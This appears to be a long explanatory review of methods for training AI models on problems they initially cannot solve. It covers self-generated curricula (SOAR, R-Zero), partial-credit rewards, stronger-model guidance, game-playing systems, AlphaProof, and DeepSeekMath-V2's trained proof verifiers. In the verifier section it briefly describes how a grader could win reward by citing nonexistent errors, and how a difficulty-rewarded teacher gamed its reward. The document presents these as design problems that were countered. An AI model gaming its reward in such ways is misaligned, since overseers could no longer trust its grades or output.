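Training with the problems SOAR generated nearly doubled pass@32 on MATH compared with training on the hard problems alone. These problems also helped on OlympiadBench, which wasn't used to train the teacher. But the untrained model already solved 7.5% of the MATH test problems when it had 32 new attempts at each, so SOAR didn't start from zero. It made rare successes more common, as POPE did with hints.

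Giving ordinary training four times as many attempts closed less than a third of the gap. However, this control doesn't match SOAR's total compute. A SOAR run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 GPUs, while training a new student took about 12 hours on eight, so SOAR used 16 to 20 times as many GPU-hours. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 5.3 points for SOAR and 7.4 for the control at pass@32 on MATH.

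Another control used a teacher whose reward for a problem was 1 − s, where s is the student's success rate, or 0 if the student never solved it. This teacher could earn high rewards with difficult problems that didn't help the student. One of three such teachers produced problems that led to little or no progress. The problems also became repetitive. By a standard measure of diversity, 128 of them contained the equivalent of about 11 distinct ideas, compared with 28 for SOAR's problems.

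Many of SOAR's useful problems had wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 33% of the answers correct, compared with 55% for the teacher rewarded for difficulty. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that varied, well-formed questions matter more at this stage than correct answers. The trained teacher was no better than the base model at solving the hard problems, so writing useful exercises seems to be a separate skill from solving them. The untrained teacher also wrote some problems that worked just as well, but it did so less reliably.

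The teacher also depends on an outcome reward, so if none of its problem sets help any student, they all earn the same reward and the teacher learns nothing. *GASP* (2026) similarly argues that SOAR's reward can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard. On the 50-step problem from earlier sections, with a success rate of about 2 in 100 million, nearly every set would earn zero unless its exercises greatly improved the student's individual steps.

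People contributed the base model's training text and the hard problems with their reference answers (359 training problems for MATH). They didn't write the exercises, and the teacher's prompt contained no sample problems. The table therefore compares human and machine help fairly directly, with the same model, the same hard problems and a similar number of extra problems (SOAR's sets contained 128 to 256). Human-written problems did slightly better on MATH and about equally well on HARP. The machine-written ones took much more computing to produce, while the human-written ones already existed.

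### Training without reference answers

SOAR needs correct answers to the hard problems, but two methods from 2025 do not. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model proposes and solves programming tasks. A task may ask for a program's output, for an input that leads to a given output, or for a program that fits a list of examples. A code executor runs each proposed program and rejects it if it fails, is unsafe or gives different results on different runs. The executor also provides the correct output, so nobody has to write an answer key. According to *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026), the skills the model learns this way carry over well to mathematics.

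R-Zero, which is unrelated to DeepSeek's R1-Zero, works on mathematics directly and has no executor to check answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers each of them ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger earns

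1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|,

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. The Solver then trains on problems where three to seven of its ten answers agreed, and the cycle starts again.

The researchers also ran Absolute Zero on the same base models. These are average scores on seven mathematical benchmarks:

| Base model | Before training | Absolute Zero | R-Zero with an untrained Challenger | R-Zero |
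|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 46.4 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.7 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.2 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Both methods helped the Qwen models much more than the OctoThinker models, which derive from Llama. Since Qwen models can improve on old benchmarks even when trained with random rewards, the smaller OctoThinker gains may better reflect how much the methods help. For Qwen3-8B, problems from an untrained Challenger produced about two thirds of the gain.

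R-Zero's gains didn't last. A separate series of measurements on Qwen3-4B followed the Solver through four rounds, with Gemini, a Google model, checking the majority answers:

| Round | Average score | Majority answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and by the fourth the score was below its first-round level. Meanwhile, the problems became harder and the majority answer was wrong more often. A second check, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave higher accuracy figures, but these also fell, from 79% to 63% over the first three rounds.

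A majority vote can't identify a correct answer that few attempts reach. Suppose five of ten answers to a problem are 12, three are 15 and two are other numbers. If 15 is correct, the Challenger still earns the maximum reward, and the Solver's update reinforces 12. The vote is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where most answers are wrong.

Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters started to get worse after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were correct, while a model with 4 billion parameters kept improving with fewer than half correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that repeatedly training a model on its own output may also make that output less varied or amplify the model's biases. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports a related pattern in models trained to use software tools. Smaller models stopped improving within a few rounds, and larger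 ones improved more slowly but for longer.

The Absolute Zero comparison gives only one score after training for each model, so it doesn't show whether the gains last, but the system's executor doesn't become less accurate as the tasks get harder. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that self-generated problems work very well where a program can verify the results, including in formal theorem proving. AlphaProof's training on generated variants of a problem is one example.

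Neither method requires human-written problems or answers, but both start from models that learned from human text, and people wrote their prompts and code. R-Zero, for example, prompts its model to write a problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The model can interpret that request only because it has learned about such students and their exams.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on human-labelled problems instead, it averaged 50.6 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 49.9 for R-Zero. Combining the two kinds of data gave 51.0. On these benchmarks, self-written problems were nearly as useful as human-labelled ones for this model. These results don't show that R-Zero can solve problems the base model almost never solves, because the researchers didn't select problems for that kind of difficulty.

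### Partial credit from tests

A program usually has to work on many inputs, so an automatic scorer can give partial credit for each one it handles correctly. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used this partial credit to study tasks that a model initially failed every time. Their set of programming problems, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tapes they carry. The researchers invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have learned it in pretraining.

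In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept exactly those tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. The researchers then trained it on 742 of them in three ways:

- With a reward only for passing every test, the model made no progress.
- With a reward equal to the share of tests passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off. Fewer than one program in 10,000 was fully correct.
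- With partial credit first and the all-or-nothing reward afterwards, it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps. Its success rate then rose suddenly, and it reached 100% on the 100 test puzzles.

Partial credit alone wasn't enough, possibly because incomplete programs can score well. For example, if half of the test tapes contain the required sequence, a program that rejects every tape passes half of the tests, and one that looks for only part of the sequence may pass most of them. Small changes to such a program can lower its score even if they bring it closer to a complete solution. The all-or-nothing reward gives incomplete programs nothing, so the update reinforces only complete solutions.

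The number of attempts per training step also helps explain the long wait. Each step used 768 attempts, so if one program in a thousand is correct, more than half of all steps contain at least one success. The warm-up therefore only had to make success rare instead of practically impossible, and training on the ordinary reward could then raise the success rate further.

On a harder family of puzzles, the model never wrote a fully correct program, although the share of tests passed rose a little before levelling off. The researchers conclude that the warm-up depends on the model's ability and the difficulty of the task.

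DELTA also tested easier puzzles in place of partial credit. Practice on recognising patterns prepared the model for the colour-sequence puzzles, and it mastered nearly all of them. Practice on treating the colours as binary numbers didn't prepare it, although those practice puzzles were about as difficult as the pattern ones. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) similarly found that adding easier examples was enough to teach a model a task it had been unable to solve, provided the examples had the right difficulty. In DELTA, the easier puzzles also had to require a method similar to the one needed for the harder puzzles, and people decided which puzzles to try.

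Partial credit can also reward a program that gains one ability and loses another. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) prevents this by giving zero reward to any change that breaks an existing feature of the software, even if the change meets every new requirement. A change that breaks nothing and meets 3 of 12 new requirements earns 0.25.

No person marked the model's attempts in DELTA, but people designed the puzzles, the language, the tests and the program that generates the puzzles. The tests provide information about what a correct solution must do, though they don't show how to write one.

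### Why mathematics offers fewer partial scores

A mathematical problem with a single numerical answer has no equivalent of a set of tests. Sun and colleagues point out that grading the intermediate steps instead is expensive and hard at scale. A proof checker can verify which inferences are valid, but as with the step scores discussed earlier, validity doesn't measure progress towards the theorem.

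Some mathematical problems have natural partial scores. If the task is to pack as many shapes as possible into a square, or to find a large set with some property, a better construction earns a higher score. There is no such score for proving that no better construction exists. Someone could divide the proof into lemmas and count how many a model has proved, but choosing lemmas that lead to the theorem may be the hardest part.

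Another option is to let a trained model score the steps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) first tested detailed rewards on an artificial task in which a model had to produce a target string. The reward depended on how many single-character changes separated the output from the target. The paper then used a step-scoring model, called a process reward model, on reasoning problems. The model being trained learned to combine partial steps from different attempts into valid solutions, some of which differed from the reference solution. This supports the paper's view that all-or-nothing rewards cause much of the apparent limit on what reinforcement learning can teach.

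However, a program can calculate the distance to a target string only if the target is known. For an unsolved mathematical problem, neither a person nor a program can measure how close an attempt is, so a scoring model has to estimate this from its training on other problems.

### Help from a stronger model

A stronger model can supply a first success by solving the problem. *SWE-growth* (2026) tested this on software repair tasks that a model had generated for itself. The student model failed all four attempts on 47 of 63 tasks. A stronger teacher model tried these tasks, and the student learned to imitate the teacher's verified solutions. On the selected tasks, the student could then produce both successful and failed repairs, so GRPO had both to compare.

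Smaller amounts of help may not be enough. In *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026), researchers replaced single steps in a student's reasoning with a teacher's steps and estimated the effect from 128 completions each. The replacement helped most on problems of intermediate difficulty. It helped little when all five of the student's attempts had failed, probably because those attempts contained several mistakes. Likewise, if a teacher makes one step of the 50-step problem certain and leaves the other 49 at a probability of 0.7, the chance of success rises only from about 1.8 to 2.6 in 100 million.

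A model can act as its own teacher if it has extra information. In *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026), a model that has stopped improving reads the reference solution to a problem and then writes its own. The method looks for correct solutions that the model could plausibly have written without the reference. This avoids some of the problems with imitating human solutions, but it still requires a reference solution.

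A student with a separate teacher no longer needs human solutions to its problems. People still contribute to the teacher's training, and to the tests or reference answers used to check its solutions. The method alone also doesn't show how the strongest available model could get past its own failures, because that model has no stronger teacher.

### A small guide that learns during the search

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, train a weaker model to guide a stronger one. Their method, Guidance-TTT, pairs Qwen3-8B, the guide, with a much larger model, GLM-5.2, which carries out the guide's suggestions. Training takes place while the system works on a single problem, and only the guide changes:

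1. A program picks an earlier solution to build on, favouring high scores and solutions it has rarely used.
2. The guide reads a summary of that solution and suggests 16 changes in plain language.
3. The larger model turns each suggestion into a complete new program.
4. A verifier runs and scores the programs, and an update makes the guide's more successful suggestions more likely.

With eight earlier solutions per update and 30 updates, a run makes 3,840 attempts. The researchers applied the method to four programming tasks, among them packing irregular pieces into a small area and speeding up a routine for graphics processors:

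| System | Packing score (higher is better) | Running time in microseconds (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained guide with the larger model | 91.89 | 1,226 |
| Untrained guide with the larger model | 84.85 | 1,257 |
| Qwen3-8B trained to write the programs itself | 41.63 | 9,665 |

With the trained guide, the larger model found a better packing solution than the best human program in the comparison, which scored 89.10. Most of the advantage over Qwen3-8B alone came from the larger model, because even an untrained guide more than doubled the packing score. Training the guide added another seven points. However, each figure comes from one search, and other changes had effects of similar size. Showing the guide two earlier solutions instead of one lowered the packing score to 82.12 but shortened the running time to 1,167 microseconds.

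Jiang and colleagues describe two ways the search goes wrong. The first, which they call credit ambiguity, occurs when a good suggestion earns zero because the larger model makes a mistake in carrying it out. Coding errors caused about 10% of the packing programs to fail. In one case, the guide suggested adjusting the search to how densely the pieces were packed, but the larger model used variables before defining them. Another attempt in the same group implemented the idea correctly and scored 91.32, but the update still treated the failed suggestion as a bad one.

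In the second kind of failure, the search gets stuck refining one approach. After the packing run found its best program at update 27, the last three updates produced 341 working programs. Seventeen improved on the solution they started from, but none beat the best program. All the solutions selected for improvement descended from a single program found at update 20. The guide kept learning from small variations of one approach, which made it less likely to suggest a different one. Similar plateaus in two other tasks ended after a few updates.

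A person could help with both problems by noticing a good idea in a failed program or by suggesting a new approach. Machines might be able to do the same, since compiler error messages already distinguish many coding mistakes from bad ideas, and a search program could reserve some attempts for less successful families of solutions.

The experiment doesn't test whether a guide can help a search find its first success, because each search began with a working program written by the larger model. Every later program that ran correctly received a detailed score. In the packing task, at least one attempt succeeded in each of the 240 groups of 16. People chose the tasks, wrote the verifiers and wrote much of the text that both models had learned from, but they gave no advice during the search.

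### Machine guidance and human hints

None of these experiments compared machine-made guidance with human-written hints on the same problems. The published results can't substitute for that comparison because the conditions differ too much. POPE trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that could write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, and measured its success on the hard problems used in training. SOAR trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and measured its success on new hard problems. DELTA used a model similar to POPE's, but on programming puzzles with automatic tests.

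A fair comparison would start with one model and a set of problems it almost never solves. Some copies of the model would train with the beginnings of human solutions, and others with machine-written exercises or a second model's advice. The comparison would have to count both the time people spent writing the solutions and the computing needed to produce the machine's guidance, which in SOAR's case far exceeded the computing needed to train the student. It would also have to test both groups on new problems, because a hint can reveal part of the answer to its problem, which an exercise usually doesn't do.

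## The record of game-playing and theorem-proving systems

Most controlled experiments use small models and short training runs. Larger systems also provide evidence, because their builders supplied very different amounts of human help. These systems also differ in design and computing power, so comparing them is less conclusive than a controlled experiment.

### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started with random moves, knowing only the rules. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), it reached that level after three days of training.

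AlphaGo Zero chose its moves with the kind of tree search that DeepSeek later abandoned when training language models. A neural network estimated who would win and suggested moves for the search to try. Because the search looked ahead, it usually found better moves than the network suggested by itself. The network then learned to predict both the search's choices and the winner of the game. The program therefore produced its own training target for every move, although the only outside feedback was the final result.

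The 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and type of network, but it started from human games and relied on some hand-designed descriptions of the board. A version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days beat it 89 to 11. Human games were unnecessary for playing Go at the highest level, and they may have held Master back.

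The computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote in a commentary quoted by Axios that systems based on reinforcement learning can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise. This is true of Go, but Go has advantages that mathematical problems lack.

### Why a theorem is harder to practise on than a game

A Go player that moves at random would practically never beat a champion, so it would learn almost nothing from playing one. In self-play, it faces a copy of itself and wins about half the time. Its opponent improves as it does, which keeps the games at the right level of difficulty without anyone having to design a curriculum.

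If a player wins each game with probability 0.5, only one in 32,768 groups of 16 games will be all wins or all losses, on average. By contrast, on the 50-step problem from earlier sections, where each step succeeds with probability 0.7, almost every group of 16 attempts consists entirely of failures.

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, point out that a prover faced with a statement that is too hard has no obvious way to generate easier ones to start with. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the AlphaProof paper, adds that mathematics has no single starting point that leads to all of its problems, unlike a board game, where every position can arise from the same starting position.

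Mathematics also has no finite list of legal moves. One proof that there is a prime larger than n uses the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. The number n! + 1 doesn't appear in the theorem, so the prover has to invent it. Polu and colleagues call this an infinite action space and handle it by having a language model suggest the next step, so the search again depends on what the model learned from human text.

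### When self-play is not enough

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, ranked above 99.8% of rated human players in 2019. As in Go, the rules determine the winner and a program can play against copies of itself, but a StarCraft player has about 10^26 possible actions at each step and makes thousands of decisions in a game.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games. Reinforcement learning then penalized it for drifting too far from human play and gave it extra rewards for constructing buildings and units in the order human players do. In a 2019 paper in Nature, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues compared versions trained with different amounts of human data and found that the version that used none was far weaker than the full system.

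A beginner that plays against itself still wins half its games, but those wins may teach it little about good strategy. Two beginners could attack each other with their first few workers in every game and never learn to build an economy. Frequent rewards were similarly uninformative in the two-chain task of Ran-Milo and colleagues. AlphaStar's comparison shows that human games made exploration much easier, but not that a program without them would fail however long it trained.

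The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has no opponent to provide a curriculum. The player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring any points. In 2015, DeepMind's general Atari program played many other games at a human level but scored zero on this one.

In 2018, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen at OpenAI overcame this with a single recording of a human playing. Their program started from a point near the end of the recording and practised until it scored at least as well as the human had from there. It then moved the starting point back and repeated the process until it could play from the beginning, eventually scoring 74,500 points. This is the same idea as giving a model most of a solution and shortening the hint as it improves.

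A program called Go-Explore made progress in 2019 without a recording. It saved every distinct situation it reached, returned to a promising one, and tried random actions from there. Its average score was over 43,000 points. When its creators at Uber also gave it information about the game, such as how to recognise rooms and keys, the average rose above 650,000. Human help was unnecessary for a first success but greatly improved the result, which is consistent with the weak claim.

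Go-Explore works like the robot experiments of Torne and colleagues, except that a program chooses where to continue exploring. Searching for new situations works well in Montezuma's Revenge because a new room usually means progress. Novelty is a much poorer guide in mathematics, where a prover can derive endless new statements unrelated to the theorem.

### Practising on statements without proofs

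Polu and colleagues, who worked mainly at OpenAI, replaced self-play with a large collection of formal statements of varied difficulty. They trained a language model with 774 million parameters on web text and mathematical writing, then on human-written proofs from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. After that, the system improved through a loop called expert iteration:

1. The model searches for proofs of all the statements in the collection.
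2. Lean checks the attempts, and the system keeps the proofs that pass.
3. The researchers train the original model again on the human proofs and all the new ones.
4. The improved model starts the next round.

The statements do not need to come with proofs. As long as the model can prove some of them at the start, it can learn from those proofs to prove slightly harder ones.

The researchers tested this on 5,600 inequalities that a program had generated by combining well-known theorems. Difficulty increased with the depth of these combinations, from 0 to 6, and there were 800 inequalities at each depth. None of the 5,600 came with a proof, but the researchers wrote proofs for another 100 easy ones. After several rounds, a model trained by expert iteration had proved six of the 800 inequalities at depth 6, while a model that made repeated attempts without training in between had proved none.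 Six is a small number, but the result is direct evidence that success on easier problems can make harder ones solvable without human proofs at the harder level.

Polu and colleagues then aimed at miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems translated into formal language. They translated 327 exercises by hand, mostly from textbooks for students preparing for competitions, and added them to the collection. The table shows how often each model solved a benchmark problem within eight attempts:

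| Model | miniF2F, validation set | miniF2F, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| New model before expert iteration | 35.5% | 31.1% |
| After expert iteration on Mathlib statements | 38.3% | 33.0% |
| After expert iteration on all statements | 41.2% | 34.5% |

Most of the rise from 29.3% to 41.2% came from changes other than the exercises. The new model had better pretraining and generated up to twice as many proof steps per attempt, and these two changes alone raised the score to 35.5%. Practice on Mathlib statements added 2.8 points. The exercises and the generated inequalities together added another 2.9 points on the validation set and 1.5 on the test set, although this run also used about a third more attempts.

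The system proved only 100 of the 327 hand-made exercises, so they may have been a poor curriculum. The researchers suspect that the set was too sparse, with jumps in difficulty that were too large for the model. They also found that the models could rarely combine more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning. They expected better results from a larger collection, which programs could produce by generating statements or translating them from ordinary language.

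### AlphaProof's eighty million problems

AlphaProof did this on a much larger scale. It combines a network of three billion parameters with a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's. People and machines both contributed at almost every stage:

| Stage | Human contribution | Machine contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text | – |
| Imitation | About 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib | – |
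| Training a translator | About 2,500 problems translated into Lean, some 50 of them with written explanations | Expansion to about 70,000 training examples |
| Reinforcement learning | About 1 million problems in ordinary language and 3,500 formal ones | About 80 million formal statements, and proofs or disproofs of many of them |
| Practice for a particular problem | 791 examples of how to vary a problem | Hundreds of thousands of variants per problem |

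The translator, a version of Google's Gemini model, wrote several formal statements for each problem, and many were inaccurate. On a sample of 50 olympiad problems, 60% of its translations were correct. AlphaProof can still practice on a mistranslation by trying to prove or disprove it. Another system, SOAR, similarly improved with exercises whose answers were often wrong, but Lean's checks of AlphaProof's work are always correct for the statement it attempted.

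No human graded AlphaProof's attempts. During training, a central program assigned problems, giving priority to new ones and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time over those it always or never solved. The program allowed a longer search after failures. Failed attempts didn't enter the network's training data. AlphaProof lost one point for each proof step, which favoured short proofs.

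The step penalty is the same for good and bad steps, so it doesn't show which steps were good. Two other features give more detailed guidance. The network estimates how many steps remain in a proof, and the search uses these estimates to decide where to continue. Lean can also split a proof into independent goals that the search solves separately.

Splitting a problem this way can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose the 50-step problem splits into five independent goals of ten steps each. If the prover has a 0.7 chance of getting each step right, it needs about 35 attempts on average for each goal, or about 177 short attempts in total, instead of 56 million long ones. But it first has to find a suitable way to divide the problem.

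### Training on variants of one problem

When a problem remains too hard, a copy of AlphaProof trains further on that problem and variants of it. A single theorem doesn't come with a curriculum, so Gemini creates one by writing simpler versions, generalisations, possible lemmas and related problems. A program checks that each variant is a valid Lean statement, and the most promising ones become the starting point for more variants.

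*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports these success rates, with computing measured in time on one of Google's TPU chips:

| Method | Average computing per problem | Past olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

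The olympiad problems come from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO), without geometry, and the Putnam is an American competition for undergraduates.

Training on variants solved many more problems than the 12-hour search, but it used up to 1,000 times as much computing. Increasing the search from two minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, had added 10 to 12 percentage points. If search alone had kept improving at the same rate for each doubling of computing, 500 days of computing would have solved about 56% of the olympiad problems and 53% of the Putnam problems, only two or three points below training on variants. The gap could be larger, since search often has diminishing returns, but the table doesn't compare the two methods with the same amount of computing.

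At the 2024 IMO, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the competition, which only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point below gold. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, far longer than contestants have.

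People translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand, although in a separate test the automatic translator also succeeded on all three problems that AlphaProof solved. When a problem asked for an answer, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest problem. It then had to prove one of the remaining candidates correct.

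Both problems that AlphaProof failed to solve were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements. On past olympiad problems, its best version solved 73% of those in algebra and 76% in number theory, but only 20% in combinatorics. Translation was also least reliable in combinatorics, where only a third of the translations in the sample of 50 olympiad problems were correct, compared with 81% in algebra. Poor translations may have given AlphaProof less useful practice in combinatorics, but the subject may also depend more on unusual ideas.

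Formal proving has improved rapidly since 2022. Polu and colleagues' best model solved 36.6% of the miniF2F test set, while AlphaProof solved 99.6% of a corrected version. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the more recent improvement to models that reason in ordinary language before writing formal proofs. One of these systems, Seed-Prover, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. Google DeepMind has since applied formal proof search to research mathematics with a system called AlphaProof Nexus.

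### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check, and a proof has no final answer that a program could compare with a known one. For example, every attempt to prove that a number is irrational can end by correctly stating that it is. Someone or something has to read the argument to judge whether it supports that conclusion.

Even an outcome reward then depends on judgement, because the grader has to examine every step of a proof to give it a single score. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and, when asked to check proofs, frequently accepted wrong ones.

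DeepSeek therefore used expert grades to train a verifier. The company collected 17,503 proof problems from mathematical competitions and had a language model write proofs. Mathematical experts graded a sample of them as 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to write a critique and predict the grade. If the expert's grade was s and the prediction was s′, its reward was

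1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while citing an error that wasn't there. Experts therefore also graded the verifier's critiques, and DeepSeek used those grades to train a second grader that checks whether the cited errors are real. Including the second grader's scores in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the critiques, as measured by that grader, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its grades for the proofs less accurate.

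A proof writer then trained against the verifier. It had to write a proof and assess its own work, and its reward was

0.76 × (proof grade) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own grade) × (quality of its self-critique).

A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns a reward of 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model accurately explains the flaw, and nothing if the model claims the proof is correct. This encourages the model to look for and fix mistakes before submitting a proof.

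### From expert grades to automatic grades

As the proof writer improved, its remaining mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. Experts at first graded new proofs with the help of the verifier's critiques. DeepSeek then noticed that checking whether a reported error is real is easier than finding one, and automated the process:

1. The verifier writes many independent critiques of a proof.
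2. For every critique that reports an error, the system makes several checks of whether the error is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest grade pass this check, the proof receives that grade.
4. If no critique reports a real error, the proof receives a 1. In unclear cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts completely. Shao and colleagues report that its grades agreed well with expert judgement. They don't report how many proofs or critiques the experts graded in total, so the amount of human work the system needed is unknown.

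Repeated checking works well if the verifier has a reasonable chance of detecting each mistake. If each critique has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, 64 independent critiques will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier can't identify why a step is wrong, 64 critiques may be no better than one. Automatic grading therefore has a coverage problem too, and new kinds of mistakes may still require an expert.

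In competitions, DeepSeekMath-V2 used this kind of checking on a large scale. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then selected the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight critiques, and wrote a new proof for every pair. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Sixteen rounds would produce more than 8,000 proofs and about half a million critiques for a single problem.

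Experts graded the final proofs:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| Chinese Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

Both olympiad scores were at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. Solutions to all three competitions were online before DeepSeek published these results, so some may have been in the model's training data. DeepSeek also reports that its model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but this is weaker evidence because DeepSeek judged the answers with the same verifier that had provided the model's reward.

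Other developers have had similar success with trained verifiers. In 2026, *MaxProof* described M3, a model that writes, checks and repairs proofs in ordinary language. Its developers designed the verifier to accept as few wrong proofs as possible. The model searches through many candidate proofs and chooses one by tournament. It scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 American olympiad, above the gold-medal threshold on both.

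### What each search could rely on

These systems differ in how they recognised success, where they found problems of suitable difficulty, and how they achieved their first successes:

| System | Judge of success | Source of graded practice | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules of Go | Games against itself | Random moves |
| AlphaStar | Rules of StarCraft | Games against versions of itself | Imitation of human games |
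| Salimans and Chen's Atari program | Game score | Later and earlier points in a human recording | Near the end of the recording |
| Go-Explore | Game score | Situations it had already reached | Random actions |
| Polu and colleagues' prover | Lean | Library theorems, generated inequalities and textbook exercises | Human text and proofs |
| AlphaProof | Lean | Translations of human problems, and variants of them | Human text and proofs |
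| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Verifier trained on expert grades | Competition problems | Pretrained reasoning model |

Only DeepSeekMath-V2 used human feedback in the narrow sense, and it did so because no program could check its proofs. Human experts mainly taught the system to recognise a valid proof. They didn't guide the search by suggesting ideas or saying which unfinished proofs were worth continuing.

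Automatic scoring isn't enough by itself to guide exploration. Montezuma's Revenge gives an exact score, but a program that never earned points couldn't learn from it. StarCraft's rules determine who wins, yet self-play without human games produced a much weaker player than training that used them. Both games require long sequences of suitable actions, and the programs needed either human examples or a better way to explore.

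Unlike AlphaGo Zero, Polu and colleagues' prover, AlphaProof and DeepSeekMath-V2 all began with models that had learned from human writing. Random legal moves in Go eventually produce a winner, but random text almost never proves a theorem. The results of these three systems show that people don't have to guide every search, but not that a system could learn advanced mathematics without human knowledge.

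People also wrote most of the original problems. AlphaProof's 80 million statements came from about a million human-written problems, and its variants began with a problem that someone had chosen. This is a small limitation in competitions, because the problems use a known set of concepts. In research, mathematicians also develop new concepts and decide which questions are worth asking. AlphaProof's creators describe doing this as a considerable next step, and regard teaching a machine mathematical taste as an open question.

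## The human share in AI results on research mathematics

AI systems began to solve large numbers of open research problems in 2026. People chose the problems in every case described here, but how much they guided the attempts varied widely. Some systems worked alone from a single prompt, while others used an approach that a mathematician had chosen.

### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a catalogue of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 problems that Bloom chose from the catalogue's 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results.

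A model receives each problem as a statement in Lean and has to write a Lean proof or disproof. It gets one attempt, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the model can run code, delegate work to other agents and read an offline collection of 476,000 mathematical papers. Nobody suggests an approach or comments on its progress. The benchmark therefore measures search without human steering, though the model can still draw on what people have written.

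Of the five models tested, only GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, solved any problems. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample for $218 and proved another for $247. All its other attempts, and every attempt by the other four models, ran out of budget.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved five problems:

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
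|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

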